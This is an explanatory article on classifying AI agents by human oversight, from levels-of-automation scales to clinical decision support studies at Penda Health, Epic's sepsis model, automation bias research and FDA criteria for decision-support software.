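# Supportive, Autonomous and Adaptive AI Agents: Classification by Human Oversight

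## The three labels and the grading of human oversight

An AI agent is software that takes in information about its surroundings and recommends or takes actions toward a goal. Agents vary widely in how much they do without a person, and people who build, buy or regulate them often sort them into three kinds. A supportive agent recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous agent selects and carries out actions within a defined scope without a person approving each one. An adaptive agent uses feedback after deployment to change how it chooses actions.

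A hospital's sepsis alert is a supportive agent. It checks a patient's temperature, pulse and blood tests for early signs of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, and alerts a nurse or doctor, who decides what to do. A driverless taxi is autonomous because it chooses and makes each turn and stop without approval from anyone in the car. A trading program that learns is adaptive. It buys and sells shares and shifts over time toward the kinds of trade that have made money, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its choices according to the rewards that follow them.

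Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent" and noted that the word may refer to a program that calls outside tools, one that pursues a goal over many steps, or one that adapts over time. The three labels appear to be common shorthand, since no founding paper or standards body seems to have defined them as a set.

The individual words appear in earlier classifications. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) summarises a 1998 article by Michael Lewis, who sorted agents by which stages of a person's dealings with a computer they take over. The seven stages, from setting a goal to judging the result, come from earlier work by Donald Norman. In Lewis's scheme, a semi-autonomous agent, such as a price-comparison service, does everything after the user has settled on a goal and an intention. A filter agent, such as an email filter,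 takes over the perceiving and judging. An adaptive agent learns from the user's past actions, predicts what the user will want next and acts on the prediction. It therefore combines learning and acting, which fall under two separate labels in the modern scheme. "Supportive AI" is one of five roles that software can play alongside a person in a different scheme, published by Cimolino and Graham in 2022, and means help with specific tasks while the user keeps primary control.

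### In, on and out of the loop

Human oversight covers the ways people monitor, approve, stop, override or reverse what an agent does. The usual terms for it describe a person's place in relation to the agent's loop of sensing and acting. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens. A person on the loop watches and can intervene. A person out of the loop takes no part while the agent operates. In a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, Bonnie Docherty used these terms to classify weapons by whether a human must start an attack, can abort it, or has no role in it.

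The same three steps now appear in corporate risk management. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, give companies a way to score the agents they build for their own use. An agent gets the lowest autonomy score if a human must be in the loop for every action, the middle score if it acts while a human can intervene, and the highest if nobody oversees it in real time. (In machine learning, "human in the loop" often refers to the people who label or correct training data. Those people may never see the finished system at work.)

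Systems with a human in the loop differ in how much control that human has. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspected the code of AutoGen, a free framework for building agents out of language models. Developers who use it choose among three settings for human input: always, terminate and never. Under "always", the agent seeks input after every step, but if the developer has also supplied an automatic reply, the agent may carry on after a delay without hearing from the user. A person who was nominally in the loop is then on the loop. Agents can also be nested, so that one converses with the user while several others work under it without asking anyone for input. Three raters scored ten applications built on AutoGen and placed seven in the band where agents never consult the user.

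Cihon and colleagues do not settle whether an agent that asks for approval after each mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that asks only after trying several search tools. The answer depends on what the clicks and searches can do, so counting approvals is not enough to decide.

### Ten levels and four functions

Engineers had a finer scale long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles with mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. Full autonomy was out of reach, and steering every joint by hand was slow, so the practical question was how to divide the work between operator and computer. Their answer included a scale of ten levels of automation, each a step in how much of the task the machine does and how much the person does. In paraphrase:

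1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing the computer an instruction to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it.
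7. The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program determines that the person should know.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

On this scale, a person is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop during the action from level 7 upward. These higher levels differ mainly in what the person finds out later, so the scale grades control for its first six levels and information for most of the rest. This is awkward because control and information can vary separately. For example, a system might need approval for every action and still show the approver almost nothing about how it chose the action.

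Intermediate levels of automation were still an advance, because designers had traditionally given each task either to the human or to the machine. Endsley and Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), set out the reasoning for these levels: an operator who keeps part of the job understands the situation better and has less trouble than one who has been out of the loop. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

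That same year Sheridan co-wrote the best-known revision. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers grade four functions separately rather than grade a system as a whole. The functions are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They wanted to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. They thought the choice mattered because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

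A simple version of the sepsis alert shows how the four grades can differ within one system. Acquisition is almost fully automatic, since the software pulls vital signs and laboratory results from the patient's record every few minutes, though a nurse may still take the temperature. Analysis is also automatic, because a model turns the readings into a risk score. Selection is mostly human. The alert may propose blood cultures and antibiotics, but the doctor can choose those, something else, or nothing, which puts this function at about level 3 on the older scale. Execution is entirely human, because a nurse draws the blood and sets up the drip. A single label, whether "highly automated" or "hardly automated", would describe only half of the system.

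If the hospital changes one setting so that the software places the antibiotic order itself unless a doctor cancels within ten minutes, acquisition and analysis stay the same, but selection and the placing of the order rise to level 6. The supportive agent has become an autonomous one that a doctor can veto, though a nurse still gives the drug.

A supportive system can be very easy to make autonomous. Fox and Khan, in *From decision support systems to autonomous agents*, described CREDO, a platform for clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. The breast cancer team at the Royal Free Hospital in London had used a CREDO system for about four years in the meetings where specialists discuss each patient. The software helped with staging, choice of tests and treatment recommendations, while the clinicians made every decision.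 But its designers had written it in a language that also permits autonomous operation, and Fox and Khan thought it would take little more than a "flick of a switch" to run any decision or plan without supervision. They expected pressure to do this because the meetings take up the time of many highly paid people.

Fox and Khan were describing how easily their own software could run unsupervised, and they left open whether that would be safe. Still, their example is hard to reconcile with the idea that "supportive" and "autonomous" name two kinds of program, because the same knowledge base can be either, depending on how a hospital sets it up.

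### Whether "adaptive" is a third class

The best argument for giving adaptive agents their own class is that a program that learns in use may drift away from the version that passed testing, while a regulator can expect a fixed program to stay as approved. The risk grows in a non-stationary environment, where statistical patterns change and past experience can mislead. A supervisor who checks actions one at a time may miss the drift, since each action can look reasonable by itself. This is a good reason to oversee learning separately, but a weaker reason to list "adaptive" beside the other two labels, because such a list implies that a system belongs to only one of them.

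The learning trader breaks that rule. If it places its own orders, it is both autonomous and adaptive, and if it sends its picks to a human trader, it is both supportive and adaptive. A driverless taxi can be autonomous without being adaptive if its model stays the same until the company releases an update.

The main official definitions treat autonomy and adaptiveness as separate properties. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition approved in May 2024 by members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and adds that such systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". Article 3(1) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act follows it closely, stating that an AI system operates with varying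 levels of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means that the law also covers systems that never change in use. The Act's recitals explain autonomy as some independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use.

Recent research also mostly treats autonomy and adaptation as properties of agents rather than types of agent. Lassiter and Bent count autonomy and learning as two of five dimensions along which a system can be more or less of an agent. Liu and colleagues include adaptation in a checklist of properties and score autonomy separately. They also sort agents into seven types, two of which, "autonomous agents" and "decision support systems", resemble the first two labels. None corresponds to "adaptive". Their list also places some autonomous systems under other types, such as a Waymo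 robotaxi under physical agents and a trading algorithm under commerce agents.

Porter and colleagues' INSYTE framework takes the separation furthest. It describes a system with eight scores from 0 to 5, which the user plots on a radar chart. Five concern the system's design, the range and difficulty of its tasks, and the variety and pace of change around it. The other three relate directly to the labels.

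| Score | Adaptiveness | Independence from intervention | Independence from oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Works only in a controlled setting without change | Cannot function without continuous human input | Someone must monitor it continuously |
| 1 | A few preset responses to one type of change | Needs frequent input, or merely informs a person's decision | Regular sanity checks during operation |
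| 2 | Preset responses to several known types of change | Needs occasional input to work at its best, or directs a person's decision | Checks in exceptional circumstances, usually at the system's prompting |
| 3 | Preset and improvised responses to a few foreseen types | Needs a little input, and only on long runs | A person assesses each mission at its end |
| 4 | Acts ahead of many foreseen types, largely by improvising | Needs input only now and then, even on long runs | Regular audits after the fact |
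| 5 | Also copes with unforeseen change and learns from it | Needs no input in any intended setting | Audits only after an accident or incident |

Porter and colleagues apply the scores to three driving components from an imagined supplier. Automatic emergency braking scores 2 for adaptiveness, 3 for independence from intervention and 2 for independence from oversight. A system that overtakes on motorways scores 4, 2 and 1. The third component, which handles junctions and roundabouts and can improve through learning when it meets unfamiliar traffic, scores 5, 1 and 0. People must therefore watch the most adaptive component constantly, partly because it is still being tested. Describing it only as "adaptive" would omit this need for constant oversight, which matters most to other road users.

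A second set of scores covers four versions of CLARA, a medical telephone assistant. The first conducts a scripted call to check on a patient after surgery. The fourth, which runs on several language-model agents, can also order tests, book scans and prescribe medicine. From the first version to the fourth, adaptiveness rises from 1 to 4 and independence from intervention from 4 to 5, while independence from oversight falls from 2 to 1, because clinicians must review more once the software can act. Another assessor could reasonably give the fourth version less than the maximum score for independence from intervention, because a clinician signs off the orders that follow the call. These examples show that the three scores can move independently, but they give little evidence of how often that happens in practice, because the framework's designers and their collaborators produced them as illustrations.

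The table also shows that "adaptive" has two meanings. For Porter and colleagues it means coping with uncertainty and change, and the motorway system scores 4 largely because it replans its path as traffic shifts. A system can do this without any change to its model. Learning appears only in the definition of the top score. In the three-label scheme, as in the checklist of Liu and colleagues, adaptive means that feedback changes the agent's behaviour. A car that swerves around a fallen branch is adaptive in the first sense, but it is adaptive in the second only if the encounter changes how it drives later. Only the second sense raises the question of who approved the change.

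### One number or several

Porter and colleagues object to scales that give each system a single level for several reasons. Such scales are rigid because one level bundles characteristics that vary separately, whereas eight scores with six values each allow 6⁸ combinations, about 1.7 million, though most will never describe a real machine. They also find the levels short on detail, and cite carmakers' use of names like "Level 2+" to get around uncertainty over where Level 3 begins. The wording can be too loose for law. In 2018 a British minister told Parliament that the SAE levels, the car industry's scale of driving automation, "lack the precision needed for technical standards". Levels also don't carry over from one industry to another. A Level 3 car has a human in reserve to take control, but a Level 3 ship on one maritime scale does not. The older scales also have little room for features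 of newer agents, such as working from loosely specified goals across many subjects.

Their most serious complaint is that autonomy levels can be misused. A company can present a system as low-risk because its autonomy level is low, even when the system operates in a fast-changing setting that makes it very hard for a human to supervise. Marketing names can also overstate autonomy and lead drivers to think a system is safer than it is. A ladder of levels also suggests that higher levels are better. Porter and colleagues warn against reading their own scores that way, since a higher score means only that a system has more of a characteristic, whether or not the job calls for it.

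The case for single scales is mostly practical. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that levels have helped people compare systems and plan development, and that some US states have written the SAE levels into law. People can remember one number and put it in a contract. Researchers also keep proposing new scales, such as the five user roles, from operator to observer, that Feng and colleagues define in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*.

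After scoring, someone has to decide whether to deploy the system and under what controls, and that decision reduces the many scores to a few categories. Liu and colleagues score twelve dimensions of risk and then assign one of three tiers. They put an agent in the top tier if it scores "high" on any one dimension, so that averaging can't hide a serious danger. An agent with one high score and eleven low ones is therefore in the same tier as an agent with twelve high scores. They accept this loss of information because a risk officer needs to know whether to require an audit log, a kill switch or an outside validator.

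Detailed profiles also take more effort. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried INSYTE, and fifteen could see a use for it in their own work. In the first round, only four of seven testers found the process acceptably easy. After Porter and colleagues reworded it, all nine testers in the second round did, though "acceptable" included the answer "some effort". One tester found adaptiveness hard to judge because it shows only once a system has faced unexpected situations in operation. Porter and colleagues replied that users should score the system as its makers intend it to operate, then compare that profile with what happens in use. This is workable, but it means the first profile records only the makers' intentions.

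On balance, a single scale seems fine for comparing versions of one product that do the same job in the same setting. If the job or setting changes, the same number no longer means the same thing. This problem is worse for the three labels because they are not in order.

### Four questions for any agent

Four questions cover most of what the labels blur together, and they need neither a worksheet nor a radar chart.

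1. Who selects the action? In the sepsis example the doctor does, and in the taxi the software does. The difficult cases are those in which a person formally chooses but nearly always accepts the machine's proposal. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can turn a recommendation into a decision without anyone changing the software. INSYTE's distinction between informing a decision and directing one is useful here.

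2. Who carries it out? This needs its own answer because selection and execution can fall to different parties in either order. A doctor may pick a drug that a pump then delivers, and a navigation app may pick a route that a driver then follows.

3. When can a person stop or reverse it? The chance may come before the action, during it, afterwards, or never. A passenger may be able to halt a taxi halfway down a street. A trader who switches off a runaway program prevents the next order, but the completed ones stand unless someone cancels them or buys the shares back. A right to intervene is worth little if the time allowed is shorter than a person needs to understand what is happening.

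4. Does behaviour change after deployment, and who approves the change? A locked model does not change through use; it stays the same unless its developer releases an update, and somebody can test that update first. An agent that learns as it works has no such checkpoint unless its operator builds one. Otherwise people have approved only the method of learning and perhaps some limits on it, and each new behaviour takes effect before anyone has reviewed it.

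## Clinical decision support in hospitals and clinics

Clinical decision support is the standard example of a supportive agent. The clinician's judgement is the main protection against the software's mistakes, so it matters how often clinicians catch them.

### One prescription in Nairobi

A 17-month-old child came to a clinic in Nairobi with diarrhoea that had started that morning. The clinician noted watery stools, no fever and no dehydration, and a stool test showed no parasites. The plan was oral rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, a drug that kills some bacteria and parasites. When the clinician finished entering the plan, the record system sent the notes to a language model. The model returned a red alert that metronidazole is not indicated in uncomplicated gastroenteritis when no protozoal infection has been found. The clinician removed metronidazole from the prescription and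 kept the rest.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes the case. The software is AI Consult, and the clinic belongs to Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics that sees more than 1,000 patients a day. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern for one, provide most of the care.

If the alert had been wrong and the child did need the drug, the officer could have acknowledged the alert and left the prescription unchanged. The model has only the typed notes, so a missing detail can lead to bad advice, and the officer who examined the child is best placed to notice. Alerts can also be wrong when the detail is in the notes. One Penda clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything and couldn't keep medication down.

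If the officer accepts bad advice, later checks are weak. AI Consult runs again on the changed plan, but the same model would probably approve a change it had just proposed. Penda calls patients eight days later and reviews staff reports of harm. Those checks may reveal a mistake, but usually too late to prevent it.

### When AI Consult interrupts

The first version of Penda's AI Consult, in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The version that Korom and colleagues studied runs automatically. Whenever a clinician moves out of one of five fields in the record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication), the system sends everything entered so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

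Green produces only a tick, and yellow produces a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red produces a pop-up that clinicians must view and acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave their decision unchanged. The tick was useful because without it clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the model when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The thresholds for each colour were also hard to set. If software raises too many unimportant alerts, people start dismissing them without reading, which is known as alert fatigue. Early versions gave red alerts for real gaps in the patient's history that were too minor to justify the interruption. Penda relaxed that threshold and kept red for missing vital signs.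 In testing, acknowledging one red alert could also trigger another check of an unfinished note and produce a further alert, so engineers changed the rule.

### What changed at the clinics

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The software ran silently for the second group so that researchers could see which alerts it would have raised. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although the two groups they compared add up to 39,579.

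A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often the panel found errors in the AI group. The main results come from the seven weeks after a one-month settling-in period.

| Type of error | Reduction, first month | Reduction, main period | Visits per error avoided, main period |
|---|---|---|---|
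| History-taking | 17% | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 14 |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. The software was slow, and clinicians were ignoring many of its alerts. Penda tracked this with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last alert of any type was still red. The rate began at 35–40% both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, so the visible alerts were changing very little. Penda then sped up the software, appointed a champion at each clinic, coached individuals and showed clinicians how their own rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

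These results are encouraging, but the raters judged notes rather than patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and notes in the AI group were longer. A fuller note can make the same care look better, which may partly explain why history-taking improved most. Longer notes are a less convincing explanation for the drop in wrong prescriptions. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error, with kappa scores between 0.22 and 0.29 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician panel and took part in the analysis.

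Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patient reports are also an imperfect measure of good care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the treatment they wanted.

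The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Korom and colleagues found no safety report in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but they found cases where clinicians had not acted on it. During the first month, an infant with fever, vomiting and low blood oxygen died after the software had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably and the system did not record acknowledgements.

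The physician panel found treatment errors in 34% of the visits that ended with a green result for treatment, compared with 68% of those that ended in red. The colours are therefore informative, but a clinician who treats green as clearance will miss many errors.

### The randomised trial that followed

From April to July 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a larger test of patient outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency care or a missed diagnosis.

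Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment can reverse the direction of the difference because the clinics contributed very unequal numbers of patients to the two groups. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the controls. Agweyu and colleagues concluded that the tool did not reduce treatment failure and that any benefit is probably modest. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

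As in the earlier study, expert reviewers rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group. But correct use of antibiotics did not improve among the patients with fever whose records they checked. The extra consultation time had nearly disappeared, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

The trial also provides rare data on how clinicians respond to alerts. The expert panel, six Kenyan family physicians, reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel judged only 28% of their responses justified. It faulted 716 responses, but officers ignored the advice in only 232 cases, so most of the faulted responses must have followed it at least in part. The reviewers may not have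 known everything the officers knew, but the main problem at Penda seems to be that clinicians don't fully use good advice.

This may also help explain why the two studies differ. Korom and colleagues measured their main effect while Penda was pushing clinicians to respond to alerts. The trial added no incentives or enforcement, which is closer to how most hospitals would use such a tool.

### The Epic sepsis model and the arithmetic of false alarms

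Ignored alerts were a known problem in hospitals well before language models. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a high score can trigger an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 would be no better than chance. At the alert threshold tested, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all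 stays.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms, but objected that it relied on billing codes, which are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests whose results varied widely, with areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83.

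In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version outperformed the original at every site, with areas under the curve from 0.82 to 0.92. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

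Even the better model produces mostly false alarms, for reasons that are easiest to see with numbers. At Michigan, the researchers set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). At that setting it correctly stayed silent for 83% of patients without sepsis (its specificity), and 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis. For 10,000 such patients, this gives:

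| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 246 | 1,630 | 1,876 |
| No alert | 164 | 7,960 | 8,124 |
| Total | 410 | 9,590 | 10,000 |

Only 246 of the 1,876 alerts (13%) are right. Most are false despite a specificity of 83% because the system wrongly flags the other 17% of patients without sepsis, who outnumber those with sepsis by more than 20 to 1. If 20% of patients had sepsis and nothing else changed, 47% of alerts would be right. A lower threshold would catch some of the 164 missed patients but cause even more false alarms.

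The table counts each patient once, while the real model keeps recalculating. Wong and colleagues estimated that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. The researchers recommended that each hospital test the model on its own patients and have a nurse or a team sort the true alerts from the false ones.

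This makes human oversight harder in two ways. A nurse who dismissed every alert in the Michigan example would be right 87% of the time, so staff learn from experience to dismiss them. The lack of an alert can also reassure staff about the 164 patients whom the model missed.

### When doctors get wrong advice

Human oversight can fail when people ignore alerts or accept incorrect ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a software security study that reviews research on automation bias, divides the effects of this bias into errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the software did not flag.

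Qazi and colleagues tested errors of commission directly in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

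Physicians with the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Because that is an average over all six cases, the difference on the three cases with altered advice was probably about twice as large. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

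The trial is strong evidence that training does not make doctors immune to wrong AI advice. It is weaker evidence about ordinary practice, because the cases were fictitious, the doctors could not examine anyone, and the AI was seriously wrong half the time, which is hopefully more often than real software would be. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with partly wrong advice do worse than doctors with no advice.

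Pathologists seem to have been more resistant in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which had experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved their estimate across a 25% cut-off to the software's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, or 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make these wrong switches more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

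AI advice can also improve clinicians' accuracy. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of that gain could come from seeing the same question twice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that avoids this problem. Clinicians in the trial diagnosed cases better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but clinicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI working alone.

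I take these results to be compatible.

If the software is usually right, following it habitually raises clinicians' average accuracy but makes them less accurate in the cases where it is wrong. Average accuracy can therefore improve even as clinicians catch fewer of its errors.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians may also become less able to check an AI system's output if they get out of practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined this risk at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Across 1,443 examinations done without the software, the share in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

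A drop of six percentage points matters to patients, but the study was observational. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones, and critics pointed out that the centres were performing many more colonoscopies, which could have left staff more tired or hurried. The endoscopists were all experienced, so the study provides little evidence about trainees, who might never acquire the skill. Agweyu and colleagues cite the study as a reason to find out which designs preserve clinicians' reasoning.

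At Penda, by contrast, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response of any type was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at 45–50% among the others. Korom and colleagues attribute the fall to learning. Clinicians could also have learned to write notes that avoid red responses, and nobody tested how they performed after the tool was switched off.

### What makes the clinician an independent check

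A clinician who has the final say can still be influenced by the software. Their decision is much more independent if they have information that the software lacks, usually from examining the patient. A doctor who reads the same notes as the model has less to add. The software's output can also depend on the clinician's judgment. Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis.

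*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they must decide before seeing it. AI Consult partly works this way, since it comments on a diagnosis or prescription only after the clinician has entered one. Everett and colleagues found no clear advantage in overall accuracy to deciding before or after seeing the advice, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well people catch rare mistakes.

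Clinicians also need a practical way to test the advice. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out, and otherwise they can increase it. Citations show the danger. In the study of 46 physicians, doctors were more likely to adopt correct advice if it came with a supporting source (77% against 34%), but their rate of resisting wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. A source that looks relevant may persuade a busy reader who hasn't checked whether it settles the case. (Whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation also matters in the US Food and Drug Administration's criteria for decision support.)

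A more promising approach is to warn doctors which advice to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians and deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The method depends on the other models not making the same mistake, and it shifts part of the checking from the doctor to additional software.

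Finally, clinicians have to be able to disagree with the AI without much extra effort or a penalty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer errors when corrections took extra effort. Software users who must approve every step an agent takes face similar fatigue. At Penda, a clinician who rightly overruled a red alert got a worse "left in red" score than one who complied. The measure made sense when most alerts were sound and clinicians were ignoring them. A hospital that wants clinicians to check the AI independently should also review a sample of overruled alerts and give clinicians credit when they were right to overrule them.

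### The four questions

1. Who selects the action? At Penda the clinical officer does, and the trial shows that this is more than a formality, since officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts that the panel reviewed. In the trials with deliberate errors, doctors also had the final say, but the software shaped more of their choices.

2. Who carries it out? People do. The officer changes the prescription and staff give the medicine. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), call the line between recommending and executing critical, and want explicit human approval for high-impact actions. Software that issues prescriptions itself, as in pilots in Utah, is across that line.

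3. When can a person stop or reverse it? The officer can reject a suggestion before anything happens to the patient, provided that the notes are up to date. Some Penda clinicians used to write them later, by which time the patient might already have collected the medicine. Penda had to coach them to enter the plan first.

4. Does behaviour change after deployment, and who approves the change? AI Consult does not learn from each visit, but Penda revised its prompts and thresholds during the first month of use, and it can replace the underlying model. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the product was outside its scope, which seems to have left approval of such changes largely to Penda. Epic's second sepsis model changes when a hospital tunes it on past patients before use. Dinc and Ardic argue against letting clinical agents modify themselves without supervision, because it becomes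 harder to reproduce a decision or establish who was responsible for it.

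## US rules for classifying medical software

In the United States, whether a program like AI Consult is a medical device depends on what data it analyses, who gets its advice and whether that person can check it. Software outside the legal definition of a device can be sold without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctors use a separate classification when they bill for services that involve software. Its "autonomous" category includes programs whose advice has no effect until a doctor accepts it.

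### Four criteria for software that is not a device

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt from regulation as a device. FDA applies them to each function separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions. The examples below come from FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document on how the agency interprets the law.

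1. Images and signals. The software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern of repeated measurements. A program that uses a single blood glucose result from the patient's record passes. One that checks the readings of a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes fails.

2. Medical information. The software must work with the kind of information that clinicians use in care, such as symptoms, test results and practice guidelines. A program that matches a patient's diagnosis to current guidelines for high blood pressure passes. One that suggests drugs after analysing a file of the patient's genetic variants fails.

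3. Recommendations to a professional. The software must support or advise a health care professional without replacing or directing their judgement. A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat passes. An alarm for stroke or sepsis fails, because FDA regards it as a specific diagnostic output or directive. Software that advises patients instead of professionals also fails.

4. Independent review. The professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure passes if it identifies the guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient's details match them and points out missing data. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails if the doctor learns that it trained on 100,000 cases but not which parts of the patient's record it used or which ones mattered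 most.

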